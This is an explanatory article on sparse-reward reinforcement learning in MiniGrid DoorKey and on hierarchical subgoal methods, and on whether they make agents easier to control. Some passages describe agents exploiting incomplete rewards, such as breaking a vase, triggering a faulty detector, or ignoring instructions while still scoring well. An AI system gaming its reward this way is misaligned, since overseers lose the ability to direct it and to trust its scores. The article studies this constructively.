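# Does breaking a task into subgoals make sparse-reward agents easier to control?

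## Why are sparse-reward agents hard to train and to predict?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In many tasks the natural reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step and positive only when the agent completes the whole task. For example, a warehouse robot is rewarded when it makes a delivery, and a program that repairs software is rewarded when the tests pass. Sparse rewards are easy to write down because the designer only has to recognise success. But agents learn from them slowly, and a reward for finishing doesn't specify how the agent should behave along the way.

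Designers usually know more about a task than its end state. For instance, they know that a locked door needs a key. One proposal is to use this knowledge in training by splitting the task into subgoals, which are intermediate conditions on the way to the final goal. The designer then trains a hierarchical policy, in which a high-level policy picks the next subgoal and a low-level policy picks the actions that pursue it. Advocates hope that the agent will learn faster and that people will find it easier to direct and keep within limits. These are separate claims, and an experiment can support one without providing evidence about the other. The difference is easiest to see in an agent that has a sparse reward and no subgoals, only a flat policy (a single policy that maps observations directly to actions).

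### A key, a door and a goal square

DoorKey is a task from MiniGrid, a library of two-dimensional grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. The agent and a key start on one side of a wall with a locked door, and a green goal square is on the other side. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation lists four grid sizes, from 5×5 to 16×16 squares, and says the sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical algorithms. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) tabulates many measures of difficulty, and all but one are higher for the 8×8 grid than for the 5×5 grid.

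The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is locked. The agent sees only part of this. It observes the 7×7 patch of squares in front of it, its direction, and a line of text stating its mission. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which uses the 8×8 version, gives a typical observation: a yellow key directly ahead, a wall to the left, empty floor to the right, and nothing in hand. An action is one move. MiniGrid offers seven actions, of which DoorKey uses five (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door). The world is deterministic by default (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, *Minigrid & Miniworld*, 2023), so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

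A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ given the state $s$ (or whatever part of it the agent observes), where $\theta$ denotes the weights of a neural network. Training changes $\theta$. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

MiniGrid's reward for success is

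$$r = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps used}}{\text{steps allowed}},$$

and the reward for anything else is zero. In the 8×8 grid the agent has 640 steps. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works through two routes on that grid: a direct one of 18 steps earns 0.9747, and one of 28 steps earns 0.9606. Even an agent that blunders onto the goal at the very last permitted step gets 0.1. So the formula contains a large jump for finishing and a faint preference for finishing soon. It contains nothing for progress. An agent that has fetched the key, opened the door and come within one square of the goal when time runs out receives exactly what an agent receives for spinning in a corner for 640 steps. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a similar key-and-door task and notes the same thing explicitly: neither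 the key nor the door earns any reward of its own.

Under this formula, the same final move from the same square earns a reward of 0.97 early in the episode and 0.16 at step 600, but the agent cannot see how many steps have passed. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) criticizes this reward for depending on history, and replaces it with a penalty of one point per step and a single reward at the goal. Different "DoorKey" experiments therefore do not always use the same reward.

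Agents do not maximise the reward of a single step. They maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct 18-step route has a return of about 0.82 at its first step, because its only reward, 0.9747, comes 17 steps later. A lucky success at step 600 has a return of about 0.0004 at the first step.

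### REINFORCE learns nothing from a failed episode

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It lets the current policy play an episode and then shifts the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat g(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) .$$

$T$ is the length of the episode, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of the action the agent took. $G_t$, the return from that step on, scales this change, so actions followed by a large return become more likely and actions followed by a negative return become less likely.

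When the agent fails in DoorKey, every reward is zero, so every $G_t$ is zero. Every term of the sum is then zero too, and the weights don't change, so the agent learns nothing from the failure. Failure carries no penalty, and the algorithm can't rank one failure above another. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) states that if every episode in a batch has zero return, the estimated gradient of plain REINFORCE is also zero.

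They also show this happening in a quite different setting, simulated auctions where any bid below a threshold loses and earns nothing. When a standard random initialisation allowed the starting policy to bid in the losing region, most runs stayed at zero reward throughout training. More worryingly, some agents that started well above the threshold improved for a while, then took an update that carried them below it. They remained near zero for the rest of training, because recovering requires winning bids and they had almost stopped making any. The frequencies will not carry over to DoorKey, because Kumar and his co-authors ran only three random seeds per setting, and bids are continuous while DoorKey moves are chosen from a short list. But the mechanism needs only a flat region of zero reward, and DoorKey has a very large one.

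A rare success does produce a gradient, but it is uneven across actions. For the lucky agent that arrived at step 600, the last move has a return of 0.16. If the agent picked up the key at step 100, that action has a return of about 0.001. REINFORCE will therefore strengthen the last few steps towards the green square over a hundred times more than picking up the key, even though the agent could not have taken those steps without it.

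A common refinement subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each $G_t$. With a positive baseline, even a failed episode changes the policy by making all of its actions slightly less likely, but this doesn't teach the agent what to do instead. Kumar and colleagues explain that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and that once the sample no longer contains successes, the remaining updates can fluctuate or cancel without moving the policy back towards reward.

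### PPO moves anyway, for other reasons

Most experiments with subgoals use something more elaborate than REINFORCE, very often PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to reuse each batch of experience for several updates without letting the policy lurch away from the one that had gathered the data. The core of the method is the clipped objective

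$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) .$$

$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the steps in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so it equals 1 before any update. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average return from that state. The clip function limits the ratio to the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2, and the minimum takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

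Suppose the old policy picks up the key with probability 0.10 and the action has a positive advantage. The objective rewards the optimiser for raising that probability to 0.12 and no further in this round. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. On seven simulated robot tasks the clipping mattered a great deal: Schulman and colleagues report an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty, where 0 is the score of a random policy. (A single task, on which the unclipped version did disastrously, accounts for the negative sign.)

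Clipping in PPO limits the optimiser's incentive to change the probability ratio in a single update, but it does not cap the ratio itself. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states explicitly that clipping is not a safety guarantee. This matters for control because PPO can still move in small steps towards any behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

What happens to PPO in a batch of failures depends on the advantage estimate. PPO normally trains a second function, $V(s)$, to predict the return from each state. From it the algorithm computes, for each step, the error

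$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and builds the advantage by adding up these errors, with later ones weighted less. Set every reward to zero and what remains is $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, a comparison between two guesses. An untrained network might value one square at 0.05 and the next at 0.08. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the error is then about +0.03, and PPO will make that move likelier, though the agent has never once seen the goal and the move may lead away from it.

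The full objective contains two further parts, a penalty on the errors of $V$ and an entropy bonus:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t - c_1\,(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right].$$

$V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is the return that $V$ should have predicted, $S$ is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights that the experimenter sets. As failures accumulate, the targets and $V$'s predictions approach zero, so the spurious advantages fade. The entropy bonus remains and pushes the policy towards choosing actions at random, which is roughly how an untrained policy behaves. So while the agent keeps failing, only errors in the value estimate and the entropy bonus change PPO's policy, and neither contains any information about keys or doors.

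They can also have opposite effects. *Action Guidance* (2020), a study of agents in a real-time strategy game, describes main agents that sometimes failed to learn anything useful. Its hypothesis is that many updates on zero-reward episodes made the policy converge too early, so entropy dropped and the agent settled on a few actions it had no reason to prefer. The remedy was to skip the update whenever a batch contained no reward. Which of the two effects dominates presumably depends on the size of $c_2$ and on how quickly the value estimates settle, so two experimenters running "PPO on a sparse reward" may see quite different failures.

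### How rare is the first success?

Everything thus hangs on the first few successes, and a little arithmetic shows how long they can take. Divide DoorKey into three stages: get the key, open the door, reach the goal. Suppose that a random policy gets through each stage with probability 0.1, and that the stages are independent. The chance that an episode succeeds is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

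or one in 1,000. It does not follow that 1,000 episodes will contain a success. The probability that all of them fail is $0.999^{1000}$, about 0.37. More than a third of experimenters who ran a thousand episodes would see a perfectly flat line, and with plain REINFORCE their agent would be, weight for weight, the agent they started with.

Suppose next that the designer adds a small reward for picking up the key. One episode in ten now includes a reward, so the chance that a batch of 20 episodes gives the agent anything to learn from rises from about 2% to about 88%. If the agent then learns to fetch the key nine times in ten, but still acts at random with the door and the goal, its success rate on the whole task rises from one in 1,000 to nine in 1,000, and the probability that 1,000 episodes all fail falls from 0.37 to roughly 0.0001.

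The figures are invented, and assuming the stages are independent is optimistic. In the real task the stages share one budget of steps, so an agent that takes 600 steps to find the key has little time left for the door. But the chances of completing each stage do multiply, and this also happens outside grid worlds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model with 14 billion parameters learning to fix bugs in real software. At the end of one run, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. A group of attempts that all scored zero supplied no gradient, and the model gained no new ability to solve bugs even though the engineers had made the training stable.

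Having few rewards does not fully explain why sparse-reward agents are hard to train. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines a task's reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and calls a task sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. The paper tests the effect of density on a small map with 101 transitions, three of which lead to the goal. Deleting up to four unrewarded transitions raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, yet a policy exploring at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often. The change in density is tiny and this is only one counterexample, but it is enough to rule out density as a measure of difficulty.

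Their alternative is to ask whether the agent has to pass through a bottleneck that gives no reward. Picking up the key in DoorKey is an example, because every route to the goal requires it and it earns nothing. To test how much the position of a reward matters, Molinghen and Lenaerts used a cooperative grid world in which agents must cross laser beams to reach an exit. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. They then varied the delay before this reward arrived from zero to four steps, keeping the amount the same. Over 30 seeds, shorter delays gave better policies, and agents without the added reward learned far more slowly than those that received it immediately. This was one learning algorithm on one map, but the sensitivity to such short delays is striking. On another map with unrewarded crossings, two algorithms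 designed to find their own subgoals did no better than an ordinary one. The obvious alternative is to have a person specify the subgoals.

### An untrained policy and an incomplete reward

An agent under a sparse reward can behave oddly for two unrelated reasons, and the remedies differ.

A sparse-reward agent can be hard to predict because it may not have learned anything yet. A DoorKey agent that circles the key without picking it up, or walks into a wall forty times, may only reflect its initial weights or the drift that PPO adds to them. Such behaviour is close to arbitrary, though it can look purposeful if the policy has low entropy, as *Action Guidance* describes. Training fixes this if the agent encounters successes, but the change may come with little warning. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained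 an agent on a small Pac-Man game with a reward only for winning and a penalty only for losing. The agent won 0.6% of its games after 1,000 episodes and 89.5% after 1,500, so inspecting it at the earlier point would have revealed almost nothing about how it would play at the later one.

The other possibility is that the agent has learned well but the reward left something out. Suppose a vase sits on the shortest route through the 8×8 grid, and walking around it takes two extra steps. The longer route earns 0.0028 less than the one that breaks the vase, and the discount widens the gap. The reward therefore favors breaking the vase, although the designer never intended that. More training makes this problem worse, because a partly trained agent may avoid the vase by accident, while a fully trained one will break it every time.

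The trained agent's behaviour is partly predictable. Zhai and colleagues prove that in deterministic tasks, with an idealised learning procedure, an agent rewarded only at the end learns to take the shortest path, though this takes more computation than when intermediate states are also rewarded. An observer who knows the map can therefore say roughly how long the agent's route will be. But the observer cannot predict from the reward anything that leaves the number of steps unchanged, such as which of two equally short routes the agent takes or what it bumps into on the way.

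The return is a useful first check on which of the two problems an agent has. If it behaves strangely and its return is near zero, it probably has more to learn. If it behaves strangely and scores 0.97, further training on the same reward is the wrong fix, and the designer has to change the reward, add a constraint, or intervene in some other way. Subgoals might help with either problem, which suggests testing whether they only helped the agent learn sooner or also changed how it behaved once it had learned.

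### What it would mean to control the agent

Controllability is how far people can determine what an agent does. It covers four properties, and a DoorKey agent could have any one of them without the other three.

The agent may reach the goal people give it, such as a green square, even when they move the square to another corner. The success rate or the return measures this.

The agent may follow instructions about how to do the task, such as fetching the key by way of the left-hand wall or waiting at the door before going through. The agent cannot learn this in standard DoorKey, because the mission text it receives is the same in every episode ("use the key to open the door and then get to the goal"). A policy that ignores the text earns just as much reward.

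The agent may avoid forbidden actions. An experimenter can test this by marking three squares as out of bounds and counting how often the agent enters them. The count has to be separate from the reward, because an agent can cross a forbidden square in every episode and still score 0.97.

Finally, people may be able to redirect or stop the agent in the middle of an episode. For example, someone might tell it to turn back or stand still while it is carrying the key to the door. Under the MiniGrid reward, an agent that stands still until time runs out earns zero, the same as for total failure, so nothing in its training favours compliance. The standard task also gives the agent no way to receive such an order.

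A learning curve plots return or success rate against the amount of experience. If the curve for an agent with subgoals rises sooner than the curve for a flat policy, that is direct evidence that the agent learns to reach its goal with less training. It is not direct evidence that the agent follows instructions, avoids forbidden squares or stops when told. Those behaviors need their own tests, because two agents can have identical curves even if one enters every forbidden square and the other enters none. An agent does need some competence before an experimenter can run these tests. For example, if it cannot open a door, the experimenter has little opportunity to find out whether it would wait there when told.

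Published work does not always separate reaching the goal from avoiding unwanted behaviour. *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Leung, Shen and colleagues, proposes that designers supply an agent's subgoals as a diagram, in order to align the agent's goals with their own and so avoid unwanted behaviour. The benefits reported from its experiments are better sample efficiency (less experience for the same performance) and higher average reward, which bear on whether the agent reaches its goal but do not measure unwanted behaviour.

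## How does a designer turn knowledge of a task into subgoals?

A designer who knows that DoorKey requires a key can use the subgoal "holding the key" in three ways. The first is to give the agent a small extra reward, say 0.1, when it picks up the key, in which case the policy can stay flat. The second is to pass the subgoal to the policy as an input, so that the network receives "get the key" alongside its 7×7 patch of squares and can act differently when the input changes to "open the door". The third is to assign the subgoal to a separate sub-policy, which only fetches keys and gives up control once it has one. All three use a prior-knowledge subgoal, meaning one that a designer (or a language model in the designer's place) supplies, so the agent does not have to discover it.

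Rewarding the agent for reaching a subgoal gives the algorithm something to learn from before the first complete success. If the subgoal is an input to the agent's policy, a high-level policy or a person can redirect the agent by changing the subgoal. Using a separate sub-policy for each subgoal prevents training on doors from overwriting what the agent has learned about keys, but each sub-policy has to learn to walk around the grid from scratch.

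Most published designs combine at least two of these uses. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) introduced h-DQN, a two-level agent that combines the reward and the input. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates the return that follows each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network, or DQN, makes these estimates with a neural network. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, h-DQN's high-level network picks a goal, and its low-level network receives that goal and picks actions until it reaches the goal or meets another stopping condition. The low level receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, while the high level receives whatever reward the environment gives.

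### Options give a subgoal a beginning and an end

The usual formal description of a sub-policy is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined by three components:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle .$$

The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$. In their example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, one that always lasts one step.

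For a designer's subgoal, $\beta$ is usually a test that returns 1 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. If the agent never finds the key, the option never ends. A rule that looks only at the current state cannot end the option after 50 steps, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose policy and termination depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

A high-level policy that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which decisions take varying amounts of time. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, every decision takes one time step and its outcome depends only on the current state and action. But a high-level policy that chooses "get the key" does not choose again until that option ends, which might be 6 steps later or 60. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026)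 describes the option as running for a random duration, with high-level decisions coming at irregular intervals.

In practice the learning rule has to keep track of time. Let $Q(s, o)$ be the estimated return from choosing option $o$ in state $s$. If the option starts at step $t$ and lasts $k$ steps, Q-learning moves $Q(s_t, o)$ towards

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o') .$$

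The factor $\gamma^k$ discounts future value according to $k$, the number of steps the option took. A plain $\gamma$ would apply the same discount after a 6-step trip to the key as after a 60-step one.

An 18-step route through DoorKey earns a reward of 0.9747. Suppose the agent spends 6 steps getting the key, 5 opening the door and 7 reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, "reach the goal" has a value of about $0.99^6 \times 0.9747 = 0.918$ when it starts. "Open the door" then has a value of $0.99^5 \times 0.918 = 0.873$, and "get the key" has a value of $0.99^6 \times 0.873 = 0.822$. A flat policy would get the same return on this route, but the high-level policy makes three decisions instead of 18, so the reward has to propagate back through only three estimates. This advantage depends on low-level policies that can already complete each stage.

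To predict the next move of an agent that uses options, an observer needs to know its current subgoal as well as its position. Sutton and colleagues point out that even if every option looks only at the current state, the agent's next action also depends on which option is running. For example, an agent standing between a yellow key and a green one may turn left or right from the same square, depending on which key it is trying to reach.

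### Reward machines keep track of progress

A designer can use an option to describe one stage of a task and a reward machine to describe how the stages fit together. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine with a fixed list of states, including a starting state and possibly some final states. One rule gives the next state when certain events occur, and another gives the reward. The designer also writes a labelling function, which returns the events that occurred at each step in the environment.

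In their running example, an agent should deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration at any time, the machine stops and gives no reward, so a reward machine can encode a prohibition as well as a sequence. The agent's policy receives both the machine's state and the environment's state, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier and ordinary algorithms still work.

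A machine for DoorKey would have states for "no key", "key" and "door open", followed by a final state for reaching the green square. The designer can reward progress by attaching a reward to any of the transitions between these states. Alternatively, the machine can track progress and give a reward only at the end, as the machine for the coffee task does.

The record alone is useful. After each step, the method that Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences works out what the machine would have done in each of its other states. Suppose the agent enters the office without any coffee. An ordinary agent learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. The counterfactual method also generates the experience of arriving with coffee and earning a reward of 1, so the agent can start learning to deliver coffee before it has ever found any.

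They also describe a hierarchical method that turns each arrow in the machine into an option. The option's low-level policy gets a bonus when the machine follows that arrow, and a high-level policy chooses among the options and learns from the machine's own reward. Over 60 runs in the office world, the hierarchical agent learned faster than the counterfactual one at first but settled on worse policies because of the bonus. The option for getting coffee earns its bonus soonest by going to the nearest coffee machine, even when using another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

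The same effect appeared in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible. Over 20 runs, the counterfactual method averaged 9 laps and the hierarchical method about 6. With the hierarchical method, the robot learned to run at full speed until it reached each point and so overshot, while with the counterfactual method it learned to brake before turning. A standard algorithm that used the same reward but not the machine's structure did no better than random after 30 million steps.

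In a second task, the robot only had to run forward past four markers to a fifth point, the only place where it received the main reward. The hierarchical method did best, reaching that point in under 90 steps. In this task, reaching each marker quickly was also the right way to reach the end. A low-level policy that learns only to reach its own subgoal won't account for what comes next, so the designer's choice of subgoals can limit how good the final behaviour gets.

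### A planner can work out the order

A designer must know roughly how to solve a task to draw a reward machine for it. Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, and add that someone must revise the machine even for a quite similar task. They instead use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of symbolic actions leading to a goal.

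A planner needs a model of the task that lists each symbolic action's preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. In DoorKey, the preconditions of "unlock the door" are that the agent holds the key and the door is locked, and the effect is that the door is unlocked. The designer also provides a mapping from each environment state to these symbolic facts.

Lee and colleagues derive an option from each symbolic action. The option may start wherever the preconditions hold. It ends where the effects hold and any precondition that the action should leave alone, such as holding the key, is still true. The planner strings the options together, so nobody has to write "key, then door, then goal". Reinforcement learning supplies only the low-level policies, which learn from the reward

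$$\bar r(s) = c_1 \times (\text{facts that changed but should not have}) + c_2 \times [\text{option not finished}] ,$$

where the bracket equals 1 until the option ends, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both negative. The agent therefore pays for each step it takes and for side effects such as dropping the key.

The side-effect penalty covers only facts that appear in the planning model. One of the test environments has balls in four rooms that are not in the planning model, so an agent could push every ball into a corner without receiving the penalty.

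Lee and colleagues trained the low-level policies with PPO or a version of DQN, and ran each algorithm at least five times. On DoorKey, the planner with PPO and hierarchical reward machines both learned from less experience than flat PPO. The planner with PPO was also steadier than hierarchical reward machines, which Lee and colleagues attribute to not having to train a high-level policy. On larger maps with four and nine rooms, only the planner with PPO learned consistently. The planner with DQN made no notable progress on DoorKey, although it used the same planning model. The PPO version trains a separate network for each option, while the DQN version trains one network that receives the option's label as an input, so the comparison does not show whether the learning algorithm or the way the subgoal was used made the difference.

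### Labels without an order

Some designers can list the events that matter but don't know how they fit together. Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, ask only for the list and a labelling function that recognises each event. For an office task, the list might be coffee, mail and office. At every step, a high-level policy picks a subtask based on the current state and the sequence of subtasks completed so far. The low-level policy earns a reward of 1 for completing that subtask and 0 otherwise.

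An agent often completes a subtask that it was not pursuing. Suppose the high level has chosen "office" and the agent happens to pick up coffee on the way. The delivery succeeds, and ordinary training would credit the choice of "office", so the high level might never learn to choose "coffee". Han and colleagues therefore change the training data to record the high level's choice as "coffee" for every step up to the moment when the agent got the coffee. Without this relabeling, the agent struggled to learn even the simple coffee task.

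The method beat all its rivals on seven of eight sparse-reward tasks in two grid worlds, with 20 runs each. On the simplest task, a method that infers a reward machine from experience did better. All the rivals except plain Q-learning had the same labels, so the advantage comes from how the method uses them. The advantage also grew with the difficulty of the task, which fits the explanation that inferring an exact machine gets harder as the correct order gets longer.

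### Goal Net on a task with two keys

In the Goal Net method of Leung and colleagues, the designer draws a graph of subgoals with arrows showing which may follow which. The graph restricts the order of subgoals more than an unordered list does, but less than a fixed plan. In their "two keys" task, set in MiniGrid, the green goal square is in a room with two locked doors, one yellow and one green. The agent can get in by using either key to open the door of the same colour. The agent, the keys and the goal square change position in every episode, and the two doors sometimes swap places.

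The graph contains two paths from start to finish, one through "obtained yellow key" and "opened yellow door" and the other through their green counterparts. At the start, the high-level policy can choose only between the two keys. Its input is the whole grid, so it can learn to choose the key that gives the shorter route.

Suppose the high level chooses the green key. The developers supply a function that converts this choice into a target in the method's "goal space", a short description containing coordinates and facts such as whether the agent has each key. The low-level network receives the grid, the current description and the target, and chooses moves. It receives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the green key and 0 otherwise. When the agent has the key, the high level chooses again, and the only choice from this point in the graph is the green door.

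The high level learns from the usual MiniGrid reward, with a limit of 300 steps. This reward is as sparse as before, and the subgoal rewards affect only the low level. Each high-level choice lasts a varying number of steps $k$, so the high level's learning rule uses the $\gamma^k$ discount from the options framework.

Both levels have to explore, which they do by sometimes choosing at random. Experimenters usually start with a high rate of random choices and lower it on a fixed schedule, but it is hard to know in advance how long a key or a door will take to learn. Leung and colleagues instead tie the low level's exploration rate to its recent success on each subgoal:

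$$\epsilon_{\text{lo}} = \epsilon_{\max} - (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min}) \times \text{success rate} .$$

For example, if $\epsilon_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.05$, an agent that never reaches the green key moves entirely at random when pursuing it. At a success rate of 50%, about 53% of its moves are random, and at 100%, 5% are. An agent that has learned to reach keys but not doors therefore makes fewer random moves when pursuing a key than when pursuing a door.

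When the high level explores, it is more likely to pick subgoals that the agent often fails to reach. The probability of picking a subgoal is proportional to $1 - \text{success rate} + \rho$, where $\rho$ is a small number that keeps every subgoal's probability above zero. If the agent gets the yellow key in 90% of attempts and the green key in 40%, then with $\rho = 0.01$ the weights are 0.11 and 0.61, and an exploring agent choosing between the two will try for the green key about 85% of the time.

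The agent may also pick up the yellow key when its target was the green one. The low level then earns 0, and its attempt ends because the agent has moved to a different point in the graph. The high level's record lists the yellow key, as if the high level had chosen it. Hindsight experience replay lets the low level reuse the attempt too. It stores a copy with the target replaced by what the agent reached, so the failed attempt at the green key becomes an example of how to get the yellow one.

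This makes good use of experience, but it also lets the agent succeed at the task without following instructions. If the yellow key leads to the goal, the high level receives the full reward even if the low level ignored its target, so the final score doesn't show whether the agent did what it was told. To measure that, an experimenter would have to count how often the target and the result match. The algorithm already tracks this success rate during training to set the exploration, but the published results report average reward.

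### What the Goal Net experiments compared

Leung and colleagues tested four agents: the full method, a version whose low level doesn't receive the current goal-space description, and two existing methods for comparison. One of these, DAQN, is also hierarchical, but its high level receives only an abstract summary of the state. The other, QRM, has no hierarchy and learns from a reward machine. They repeated training five times in each environment and presented the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

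On the two-keys task, the agents trained for 50,000 episodes, except QRM, which needed more. The full method learned fastest, with the reduced version slightly behind. DAQN levelled off at a lower reward. DAQN's summary includes which keys the agent holds but not how far away they are, so both keys look equally good. QRM eventually did better than DAQN but took much longer than the full method, which the study attributes to QRM's lack of hindsight replay.

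The next test used MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator, with camera images as observations. The agent had to visit a blue and a yellow marker, in either order, before going to a green goal, and it received no reward if it reached the goal before visiting both. The full method and the reduced version performed about equally well, though the reduced version was less stable. DAQN was again worse, because it couldn't determine which marker to visit first. QRM learned faster than in the two-key task, probably because the agent had only three movements to explore.

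The last test used 30 simulated kitchens from AI2-THOR, a 3D model of home interiors. The agent had 200 steps to close the fridge and then switch off the light. The order never changed, so there was no high-level policy to train and the test measured only the low level. DAQN performed about as well as the full method in this test, which suggests that the full method's advantage elsewhere came from letting the high level see the whole state. Training and testing used the same kitchens, so the results don't show how the agents would behave in a new one.

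Every agent in these comparisons had subgoals. To make the comparison fair, Leung and colleagues gave DAQN the same allowed choices from the Goal Net graph and built QRM's reward machines from the same graphs, in most cases with a reward of 1 for each subgoal. The comparison supports their claim that their method uses a designer's knowledge well. But no agent learned from the sparse reward alone, so the study doesn't show how much the subgoals themselves helped. The comparison with QRM doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy either, because QRM lacked hindsight replay as well as the hierarchy.

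They leave safety to future work. They expect that Goal Net could help create agents with controllable policies, and suggest adding goals for what an agent should maintain or avoid.

### What the designer has to supply

The methods differ mainly in who decides the order of the subgoals.

| Method | The designer supplies | The order comes from |
|---|---|---|
| h-DQN (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Goals and a test for each | The high-level policy, by learning |
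| Reward machines (Toro Icarte and colleagues) | Events, a labelling function and the machine | The machine, with some choice left to the agent |
| Planner options (Lee and colleagues) | Preconditions and effects of each symbolic action, and a mapping from states to facts | The planner |
| Composed subtasks (Han and colleagues) | Labels and a labelling function | The high-level policy, by learning |
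| Goal Net (Leung and colleagues) | A graph, a goal space and a test for each subgoal | The graph, with some choice left to the agent |

Every method needs a test for whether the agent has reached a subgoal. This is easy in a simulator, because the program already records facts such as whether the agent holds a key. Even in the AI2-THOR kitchens, where the agents worked from camera images, the simulator provided the coordinates of the agent, the fridge and the light switch. A robot in a real kitchen would need a detector for "fridge closed", and the low-level policy would learn to do whatever triggers the detector, even when the detector is wrong.

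Specifying a stricter order than the task requires can also do harm. Toro Icarte and colleagues adapted a set of crafting tasks in which making a bridge meant getting iron, then wood, then using a factory. Their reward machine lets the agent get the iron and wood in either order, because the task doesn't depend on which comes first. Requiring iron first would sometimes make the agent walk past the wood and come back for it later.

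Sometimes the designer can't know the best way to divide a task. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) describes three robots that must repair two communication stations after two of the robots have met at a headquarters. Nobody knows beforehand that one area of the map has room for only one robot at a time. Several ways of dividing the work would complete the whole task once every robot has done its part, but some are slow and others may be impossible on the actual map. The paper's method generates a list of candidate divisions, tries them during training, and increasingly favours those that earn more reward. A person still has to write the reward machine for the overall task.

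## Do subgoals speed up learning with REINFORCE, PPO and similar algorithms?

In most published comparisons, agents with subgoals learn in fewer steps than the baseline agents. The size of the gain depends heavily on what the baseline agents lack. Agents with subgoals usually get other help too, such as extra reward, a map of the task or earlier training, and experimenters rarely give all of it to the baseline agents.

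Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) address this question most directly in *Hierarchical Policies of Subgoals for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add a "subgoal embedding", based on prior knowledge of the task, to both REINFORCE and PPO and test the result in DoorKey. They argue that agents with too little reward feedback produce "unsafe and strange actions", and their aim is partly to make behaviour safer and more controllable. In the abstract, they report that training converges faster and that their experiments show the method is effective, but they mention neither a count of unsafe actions nor a test of whether the agent follows instructions. Faster convergence would shorten the stage in which an untrained agent acts almost arbitrarily, but it would not correct a reward that leaves something out.

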